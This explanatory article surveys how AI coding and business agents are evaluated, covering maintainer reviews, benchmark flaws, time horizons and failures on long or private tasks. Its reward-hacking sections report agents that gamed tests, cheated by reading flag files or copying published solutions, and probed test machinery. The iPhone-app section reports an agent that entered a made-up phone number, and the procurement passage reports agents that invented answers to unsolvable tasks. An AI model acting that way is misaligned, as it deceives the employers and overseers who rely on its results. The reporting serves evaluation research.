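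METR did not conclude that agents are unable to meet maintainers' standards, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and sends a revised version. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old, so the finding that maintainers would refuse about half of passing changes is no guide to how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would do. The finding about the benchmark should hold for longer, because its tests still do not check most of what the maintainers objected to.

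### Larger changes

An earlier, smaller METR study, *Research Update* (2025), used larger tasks. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. Maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to complete each task, and their versions changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the March 2026 sample.

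The agent passed the human authors' tests on 38% of attempts. METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that a project could merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, and three had faults in formatting or data type declarations. In one, the reviewer judged the core of the task missing or wrong. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt mergeable, about a third of the time the original authors spent on the whole job. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the projects' own maintainers did not make them.

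None of the four passing attempts in 2025 was mergeable, while maintainers accepted half in 2026, but four attempts are too few to show a real difference. If each had an even chance of being mergeable, there would still be a one in sixteen chance that none of the four was. The standards also differed, since missing tests counted against the agent in 2025 and the 2026 reviewers ignored them. Still, a larger change gives an agent more chances to make mistakes, and all 15 attempts in 2025 had at least three of the five kinds of fault that the reviewers looked for. Projects the size of stdlib also need strict rules on documentation and formatting, so a company might well accept the same code for a small internal tool.

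### When correct work fails

Tests can also fail work that a maintainer would accept. Brand and Denain found a SWE-bench Verified task whose problem report describes a bug with negative hours, while the tests also check negative minutes. An agent that fixed exactly what the report described would fail. They counted the task as flawed, but they were being deliberately strict, and a careful engineer would arguably have checked minutes too. In June 2025 they estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks were invalid.

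In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 as broken. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks overall were broken.

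Some of the broken tasks had tests that required a particular way of writing the code, which the instructions never mentioned. Others had instructions that left out a requirement the hidden tests enforced, or that pointed towards the wrong behaviour. These flaws make agents look worse than they are. The remaining type of flaw, tests that covered too little, has the opposite effect because an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers saw this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the benchmark's tasks, more than twice as many as the agents did.

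The high scores on SWE-Bench Pro are a little suspicious. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. This may happen because the tests are too loose, the model's solution happens to meet an unstated requirement, or the model reproduces the original solution from its training data.

These audits also affect how to read METR's March 2026 result, because METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every change that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failing changes covering 27 tasks and found one task where valid work had failed the tests, but the sample wasn't random. If valid work fails more often than that, METR somewhat undercounted the changes maintainers would accept, and the true gap is narrower. METR's main observation would still stand, because it concerns changes that passed.

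### The requirement gap and the model gap

A grader can therefore be too lenient and too strict on the same benchmark. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, offer a framework for the lenient errors, which are the more dangerous ones once software is in use. They describe software development as a loop in which a developer or agent keeps revising an implementation, P, until an evaluator, E, accepts it. The evaluator relies on a set of requirements, R, which record what the software should do. It also relies on an environment model, M, which has nothing to do with AI models and consists of assumptions about where the software will run, such as the data it will receive and the ways its machines may fail. The loop stops when

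E(P, R, M) = pass.

The client wants the program, P, to satisfy their actual intent, I, in the real world, W, where it will run. The requirements, R, only approximate I, and Krentsel and colleagues call the difference the *requirement gap*. The model of the world, M, only approximates W, which leaves a *model gap*. Passing the tests therefore shows, at best, that P meets R under M.

The main example is a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. An agent was asked to make one faster. Its version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The benchmark generated its test values by a predictable rule, so the program recalculated each value instead of looking it up. Nobody had written down that a store must keep its users' data, which was a requirement gap. The predictable test values were a model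 gap, because real users' data follows no such rule. Realistic test data would have exposed this program, but the written requirements would still have been incomplete.

Krentsel and colleagues also describe an *evaluation gap*, where the software breaks a written requirement under the assumed conditions and the tests miss it. A mathematical proof that the software meets its requirements can close this gap but not the other two, because a proof also takes R and M as given.

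The maintainers' refusals fall into the same categories. Some changes broke other code. The requirement was clear enough in those cases, but the tests didn't cover it, so better tests would have helped. Other changes ignored project conventions that the problem report didn't mention, and more tests of the same kind would not have caught them.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that even with better requirements, nobody can generally certify that the requirement gap is closed. This is partly because people often can't state a rule that they would apply without hesitation to a concrete case. They also find out what they want by seeing results. A manager may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid out the first four-figure one. And a complete set of requirements would have to cover every situation that might arise. The case against certainty is convincing, but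 companies use imperfect software every day. They care more about how large the gaps are and how much harm an error does, and the framework doesn't measure either. Krentsel and colleagues recommend using evidence from live use to keep narrowing the gaps.

### Reward hacking

These gaps become more dangerous when a process searches for ways to pass the tests. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high grade, including shortcuts. Something similar can happen within a single job when an agent is told to keep going until the tests pass. It may try dozens of versions and stop at the first one that passes, even if that version doesn't do what the client wanted.

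This is usually called *reward hacking*. Krentsel and colleagues define it as a wrongly accepted result that the process selected because exploiting a gap improved its score. Suppose an agent speeds up a program by removing its locks, which stop two operations from altering the same data at once. If the tests never make two operations collide, the program looks faster and just as correct. A collision bug that escaped the tests without making the program faster would be an ordinary mistake rather than reward hacking.

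Agents also find shortcuts outside the code they are supposed to write. In several attempts in the 2025 study, the agent found the original human solution on GitHub, and METR had to exclude those runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how common such behaviour is on a cybersecurity benchmark, where an agent is meant to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text called a flag. The study tested 22 models on 23 tasks and audited every run. With no instruction about cheating, models cheated in 37.1% of their passes, either by looking up published solutions or by reading the flag from files used to run the test. Not counting those passes lowers the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

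In that first condition nobody had forbidden the agents to search the web, so "cheating" may be too harsh a word for some of what they did. Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately and, in the strictest version, listed the banned behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under an instruction not to cheat. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test machinery. Clear instructions evidently help a lot, but an employer who sees only the test results can't tell which passes are genuine.

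### Grading for the merge decision

If ordinary tests leave out much of what maintainers care about, maintainers can write it down themselves. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had them do this for a benchmark called FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, from June 2026, in which maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped build 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. Every task has a list of criteria. Some are *blockers*, which work must meet before a maintainer would merge it, and an attempt that fails any blocker scores zero. An attempt that passes them all gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets, including lesser ones such as readability.

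The grader runs ordinary tests, and it also runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code. Those should fail, because a test that passes on broken code hasn't detected the problem. Another check limits which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model reviews the code's style and design. A language model can also adapt the tests to the agent's solution, so that valid work doesn't fail over a different function name.

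In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent only the first line through the function and the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text either way. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of these warnings would go there. The maintainer treated this as a blocker, but a test that only compared the program's output would have passed.

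Task authors also had to test their own grading criteria, first by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution and then by writing a valid solution that might fail. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over rival benchmarks, but they describe it as a reduction in wrongly accepted work in one place and in all grading errors in another, so it is unclear which they mean.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, uses tasks from more projects, with larger changes and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, so an agent told about a bug in one part of the code should also fix the same bug in a neighbouring part. This requirement resembles the case of negative hours and minutes, which Brand and Denain counted as a flaw in the test. Whether an unstated requirement is unfair depends on how much an agent could reasonably infer from the surrounding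 code, and experts will sometimes disagree about that.

| Model | Version 2.0 score | Version 1.1 score | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These are the launch scores of some of the models Cognition tested. Models that scored within about ten points of each other on version 1.1 are nearly 28 points apart on version 2.0, which suggests that the older version did not reveal differences in how well they handle incomplete instructions. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

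The 49.1% figure is an average score, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. An attempt scores zero if it fails any blocker and can't score more than 100%, so at least 49.1% of attempts must have cleared every blocker, and probably more did. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition publishes a separate pass rate, and version 1.1 gives zero to any run flagged for unfair use of the internet, which guards against the copying that METR found in 2025.

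FrontierCode still only approximates a maintainer's judgment, though much more closely. Maintainers wrote the criteria, but programs and a language model apply them, so an agent might find gaps in these checks too. The standard may also be higher than the one projects use in practice. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition says its reviews often found subtle problems in the merged code, including a security hole in one case. The agent also doesn't get a maintainer's comments and a second try. In a real project, the maintainer could have pointed out the half-converted warnings in a one-line comment, and the agent would probably have fixed them within minutes.

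## Why do agents fail more often on longer tasks?

A long task gives an agent more chances to make an error, and each error can spoil more of the work that follows. In a small change, a maintainer can spot a half-converted warning and ask for a fix straight away, but an agent working alone on a larger job might copy the same mistake into thirty more files before anyone looks.

### How errors compound

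Suppose a task is a chain of steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the result. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n. At 95% per step, the agent completes ten steps 60% of the time and fifty steps 8% of the time. To complete fifty steps 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

This calculation assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent, and that the agent never recovers from one. The last assumption is the least realistic. A coding agent that mistypes a file name gets an error message and tries again. If the agent still errs on 5% of steps but repairs four out of five of those errors, only 1% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of completing fifty steps rises from 8% to 61%. How often an agent recovers can therefore matter as much as how often it errs. An agent can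 more easily repair a mistake that crashes a program than one that causes no visible problem, such as a wrong exchange rate in a spreadsheet.

A large amount of work isn't necessarily a long task in this sense. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A week's worth of unrelated invoices is similar, because an error in one doesn't affect the others. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Errors can compound in this kind of work, so engineers try to split it into pieces they can check separately.

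### How METR measures a time horizon

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Its 228 tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from a few seconds to about 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

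An agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t. The curve's formula simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

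The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the agent spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to each task, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. An experienced employee who already knew the code might need far less time, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can do 12 hours of that employee's work.

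### The latest estimates

METR estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 3 hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February 2026. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that an agent fails to find the upper limit of the agent's ability, and few of METR's tasks are hard enough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* counts 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an early estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are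 unreliable with this set of tasks.

Agents also get credit for successes they did not earn on some long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reviewed passing runs on tasks of more than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. Longer tasks would help with the first problem, but they are expensive to prepare. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and it may be hard to find someone willing to take a month off to do it.

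The rate of progress is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, re-estimates the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

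METR has since added much longer tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The 16-hour warning applies to the older tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

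Horizons on a company's own work may be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their researchers use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had not measured those models directly, so Naam derived the estimates from a general index of AI capability. Some of the difference may come from that conversion, but the error would have to be enormous to account for a ratio of 33.

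### Ord's constant-hazard model

An employer usually needs an agent to succeed far more than half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple way to estimate the horizon for other success rates from the 50% horizon. His method comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines last. It uses the *hazard rate*, which is the chance of failing in the next moment, given that nothing has failed so far. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard rate is the same for every minute a person would need for the task. He reasons that a task may consist of many steps, any of which could end the attempt, so this is the compounding calculation with minutes in place of steps.

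If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the chance of getting through a task of length t is

S(t) = e^(−λt).

By definition, the agent succeeds half the time when t equals its 50% horizon, T50. So e^(−λT50) = 1/2, which gives λ = ln 2 / T50. Substituting this into the first equation gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

An agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, behaves like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 50% of 16-hour tasks should complete 25% of 32-hour tasks.

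The formula can be rearranged to t = T50 × log2(1/p), where t is the longest task that an agent can complete with probability p. An agent with a 16-hour horizon has an even chance of completing two days of skilled work, but the longest task it can complete falls to about 5 hours at 80%, 2.4 hours at 90% and only 14 minutes at 99%.

### Is the hazard rate really constant?

Ord changed his mind about the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

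S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k).

When k is 1, this is the constant-hazard formula. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every AI model, and usually about 0.6.

The table compares the two formulas for an agent with a 16-hour horizon.

| Success rate | Longest task if hazard is constant | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37 hours | 65 hours |
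| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

If an agent's hazard rate falls during a task, it does better on tasks longer than its horizon, and worse on shorter ones, than it would with a constant rate. This is a problem for a company that needs 90% or 99% reliability, because the agent can be that reliable only on tasks shorter than its horizon.

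METR's estimates also suggest that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. Metavert reports that in May 2026 METR estimated that the best public models had a 50% success rate on tasks about 12 hours long and an 80% success rate on tasks about 1.5 hours long. The ratio between those lengths is eight, whereas a constant hazard rate would make it 3.1. However, the confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate extends down to 5 hours, which would bring the ratio close to the 3.1 Ord first predicted. Hamilton's finding that k is below 1 for every model is stronger evidence than this one ratio.

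The curve near 99% is much less certain. METR tried about a dozen reasonable ways of fitting Opus 4.6's results, and the 80% horizon varied by a factor of two. Agents sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, and these failures distort the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, despite the better record. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. Under Ord's original formula, which assumes a constant hazard rate, a 9-hour 50% horizon implies an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, so odd failures on easy tasks account for much of the apparent departure from that formula.

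Ord notes that METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than a Weibull curve, but the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. He concludes that nobody knows which is right. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. If a supplier calculates a 99% horizon from a 50% one, the result depends mostly on which curve they chose.

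A task's length is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a human needs, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The constant-hazard formula instead implies a large difference in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, since it predicts that an agent with a 30-minute horizon will succeed on 95% of 2-minute tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as tasks got longer.

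The data in these studies record only whether each attempt passed, not when the agent went wrong, so the hazard rate comes from comparing short tasks with long ones. That rate could appear to fall just because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If some tasks stop an agent almost immediately and others give it no trouble at any length, the average success rate will level off as tasks get longer, even if the agent never becomes less likely to fail as it works.

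### The same task, run again

Repeated runs support this explanation. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its time horizon, which was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 passed about a third of these tasks on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest.

If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance of success on every run of every task, only about 3% of tasks would have the same result in all six runs. In fact, about two thirds did. Its 50% average therefore came mostly from tasks it completed every time and tasks it failed every time, while results on the rest varied between runs. On Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistency, which has a maximum of 1, GPT-5 would score at least 0.67 on these tasks.

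An employer can benefit from this consistency only by finding out which jobs the agent reliably completes and which it reliably fails. If an agent produces a report every Monday, a few weeks of checking would show whether it can do the job. On a one-off project, the employer sees a single result and can't tell whether the agent would get the same result if it tried again.

GPT-5's pattern may also be unusually favourable, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and a fixed environment. In APEX-Agents, which simulates office work, agents completed many tasks on some attempts but not on others, so much of the variation was between runs of the same task. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model accounts for variation both between tasks and between runs of the same task, because treating every run as independent overstates how much evidence repeated attempts provide.

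### What goes wrong during a long run

A long task can fail because of a decision in its first few minutes. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, before its release in June 2026, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved several that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. An agent that optimises the wrong measure can carry out every later step competently and still deliver something useless. The compounding calculation does not account for this kind of failure, because no later step contains an error.

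Agents also lose track of what they have done. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*, and a long run eventually exceeds it. The harness then has to summarise earlier work or store it in files, which the agent has to know when to check. If a summary leaves out the reason for a decision, the agent may reverse that decision. A person can also forget details of a week-long project, but usually remembers that there was something to look up.

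An agent's earlier mistakes can make new ones more likely, because a language model bases each output on everything in its context, including its own errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a simple task, keeping a running total over many turns. They put varying numbers of wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model's later answers were, even when the record's length stayed the same. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned in writing before answering largely avoided it. Today's leading agents reason this way, so the effect is probably weaker in them. But they can still treat an error in a file or summary they wrote earlier as fact.

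These problems would matter less if agents reliably checked their own work, but they tend to overrate it, as they did on the freelance projects and Epoch AI's tasks, and they can't repair faults they don't recognise. Models also showed poor judgment in METR's November 2026 tests. In one, they did worse than humans at scoring other people's philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, they designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

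Long runs also give agents more time to find shortcuts that earn credit without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites results from SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming tasks where the average run used 27.2 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). No combination of model and harness in the benchmark's initial study succeeded on more than 30% of first attempts, and 13.8% of runs included reward hacking.

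### Ten days with an iPhone app

In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues saw several of these problems develop when they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Besides writing the app, which was the easy part, the agent had to set up security certificates, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms, submit the app and respond to the reviewers. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-source harness OpenClaw, with its own virtual Mac and accounts for email, code storage and Apple's developer service.

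In about 45 minutes, the agent built a breathing-exercise app, completed the paperwork and submitted it to Apple, which approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, but Kapoor and colleagues blamed the agent for only one of these interventions. Apple's rules or the experimenters' safeguards required some of the others, and one followed a crash in the harness. Kapoor and colleagues classified the crash as outside the agent's control, but acknowledge that this was a judgment call.

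That intervention came when the agent couldn't find login details it already had. After asking for help, it found a stored access key in the expected place and carried on. It knew how to log in but had lost track of where the details were. This happened while it was monitoring the review, which would take a human developer almost no effort. The time a human would need is a poor guide to difficulty in such cases, because a person waiting for an email does something else, while this agent kept checking and adding to its history.

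The waiting was also expensive. Building and submitting the app cost $25, while checking the review status cost about $975, bringing the total to about $1,000. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, handed the checks to secondary agents and began using shorter daily memory files, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Kapoor and colleagues think changes to the harness could reduce the total by a factor of ten. A scheduled check every few hours would surely have been enough.

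The experimenters found a more worrying problem only when they read the logs. Apple's form had a field for a phone number, and the agent filled it with a made-up number of the kind reserved for fiction. It had asked for help with the login details, so it could have asked for a phone number too. The experimenters had told it that they would count avoidable requests for human input, which may have encouraged it to guess. Companies that reward agents for working without interruption could create the same incentive.

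Apple's reviewers accepted the app with the false number, a sound switch that did nothing, and a store screenshot with visible formatting errors. A client who had paid for the app would probably have sent it back. The test shows that an agent can get through most of an unfamiliar bureaucratic process, but it was a single run after two rehearsals and about eight hours of human preparation. Apple raised no substantive objections, so the agent never had to deal with a rejection.

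### A vending machine business

Andon Labs, a company that tests whether agents can run businesses, has studied much longer chains of decisions. It worked with Anthropic on a small office shop that Claude managed, which Kapoor and colleagues describe as having real customers, inventory and money. Its *Vending-Bench* (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine, so that the trial could be repeated. Each agent started with $500 and had to order stock, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. None of these decisions is difficult, but a run could last months of simulated time and use more than 20 million tokens.

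Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of about $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs. A person who tried the same simulation ended with $844. In Sonnet's worst run, it sold nothing and finished with $476, less than it started with. Every model had runs that failed, usually after a small misunderstanding about a delivery or a forgotten order. In one run, the agent assumed that its stock had arrived when it hadn't, failed to restock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the daily fee was still charged to its account, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

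These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the timing of the failures is more informative. Andon Labs found no clear connection between when a run failed and when the agent's context window filled up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented the failures. The agents did not recover once they had formed a wrong belief. Sonnet, for example, could have checked its stock and waited another day for the delivery.

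## What does proprietary work demand that public test tasks leave out?

In Andon Labs' simulated business, an agent that was unsure about a delivery could check its stock, but company work often depends on information that nobody wrote down or that the agent has no permission to see. Public benchmarks mostly leave this out because their tasks have to make sense to anyone who downloads them.

### Four kinds of missing context

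Some facts exist only inside an organisation, so a model can't have learned them in training. In a clinical trial, for example, the protocol sets the day from which staff count a patient's later visits and the range of dates for each visit. General medical knowledge is little help in choosing the starting day, because it depends on the trial. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from companies' own work, tested agents on calculating these date ranges. An agent that picked the wrong starting day got every later range wrong.

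Unwritten conventions are harder to supply, because the people who follow them may not be able to state them. In one AlphaEval recruitment task, the agent receives 24 CVs for an internship at a start-up accelerator and must choose exactly six. It can check whether a candidate has done an internship of more than three months, but it also has to judge "passion for cutting-edge technology". The grader compares its choice with the candidates the company interviewed. If the company also chose six, picking at random would score 25 out of 100 on average. No agent averaged more than 39 across the hiring tasks. Another recruiter might not have matched the shortlist either, but there is no human score for comparison.

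Company rules can also conflict or change, as with the $45,000 invoice, whose written procedure was out of date. In AlphaEval's procurement tasks, agents choose parts from a price list to meet a set of requirements, and sometimes no choice meets them all. Most agents then made up a "best effort" answer instead of reporting that the problem had no solution. An experienced buyer would probably know which requirement to relax, or whom to ask. Several of the companies also raised their standards during the study because the agents were getting better.

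The last problem is restricted access. Suppose a bank asks an agent to tell a customer why a transfer was delayed. The reason may be in a fraud-screening system that only a few employees can open, and in many countries staff aren't allowed to tell a customer that the bank has reported a suspicion. The agent can't answer without access to that system, but if it has access, it may tell the customer something it shouldn't. AlphaEval hardly tests how agents handle restricted access, since the companies supplied anonymised data and the agents worked in isolated test environments.

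### Tasks from seven companies

Lu and colleagues based their tasks on what seven companies needed agents to do, whereas SWE-bench's tasks came from finished repairs. They spent about a month with each company, meeting at least weekly, and turned the companies' requirements into 94 tasks in recruitment, finance, procurement, software, healthcare and technology research. They estimate that the tasks would take professionals 2,420 hours, or about 26 hours each.

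Much of that month went into finding constraints that outsiders could not see. A company that manages clinical data first described its need as converting Word documents into a structured file format. In later meetings, the work turned out to include identifying the trial's phases, finding the rules that trigger each visit, matching them to form fields and checking the result for contradictions. Across the project, specialists considered some requirements obvious even though no written specification contained them. Lu and colleagues deliberately left some of this vagueness in the tasks, because spelling everything out would have removed what made the work difficult.

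They tested 14 combinations of a model and a commercial harness. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex. Scores also varied widely by type of work. Opus 4.6 reached 88 on procurement in two other harnesses, while its best healthcare score was 50.

As with Epoch AI's rubrics, the average includes partial credit, and some outputs contained sound analysis in a format the company could not use in its next step. Opus 4.6 also judged many of the tasks and could have favoured its own work. But on a sample of 1,000 marks, it agreed with one human expert 85% of the time and with another 90%, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

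The benchmark can't show how much of the shortfall comes from hidden constraints, because its tasks are also long, and long tasks are hard for agents even when nothing is hidden. Separating the two causes would require rerunning the same tasks with every constraint written out. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, so newer models would probably score higher.

Companies that sell AI products often don't know how well their own agents cope with such work. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 of them. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their agents, and 19 relied on developers to test them as a side task. Seventeen had little confidence that they could tell whether a new model improved their product. The sample is small, but these firms work with agents every day, so an ordinary buyer is unlikely to be better prepared.

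### Do scores fall on unseen material?

If agents depend on having seen similar material before, they should do worse on private tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), the coding benchmark that OpenAI recommended and then audited, tests agents on both public and private code. It includes 731 public tasks from 11 open-source projects and 276 commercial tasks from 18 private codebases, which Scale AI bought from start-ups. Deng, Da and colleagues publish the commercial results but not the code.

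Mercor offers a similar comparison for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional documents. It wrote an extension of the test and lists each model's score on both versions. The table shows the models with scores on both the public and the private tasks.

| Test | Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, 2025 | GPT-5 (high effort) | 41.8% | 15.7% | 26.1 |
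| SWE-Bench Pro, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 9.1% | 33.6 |
| GDPval, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| GDPval, September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| GDPval, September 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| GDPval, September 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| GDPval, September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Every model did worse on the private tasks, but the coding gap is probably smaller than it looks. Deng and colleagues give a test date of 18 September 2025, yet their public results include Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out in October. The public and commercial scores may therefore come from different runs with different settings. According to OpenAI's audit, the best public score was initially 23.3%. If the best commercial score, 17.8%, also dates from then, the original gap was 5.5 points.

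One of three possible explanations for the drops is that models have memorised public tasks, or that developers have trained them on very similar ones. Deng and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing projects whose licences make companies wary of using the code, but a licence doesn't stop a developer from copying public code into a training set. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) tested memorisation more directly, using newer coding problems. The best agent solved 22.96% of those from projects in the original SWE-bench and 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the other projects were smaller and simpler. This suggests that familiarity with the projects helped, but the difference is only about four points, and the two groups of projects may differ in other ways.

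In the GDPval scores, Fable 5 had the lowest public score of the five models and the highest private one. This change in order suggests that the other four models had benefited more from practice on tasks like the public ones. If Mercor's private tasks were only harder, all the scores should fall but the order should stay roughly the same.

The private tasks may also just be harder. A start-up's code can be messier and less well documented than a popular open-source project's. Mercor doesn't explain on its leaderboard how it made its tasks. Neither comparison includes human scores. If skilled people also did much worse on the private tasks, difficulty would explain most of the drop.

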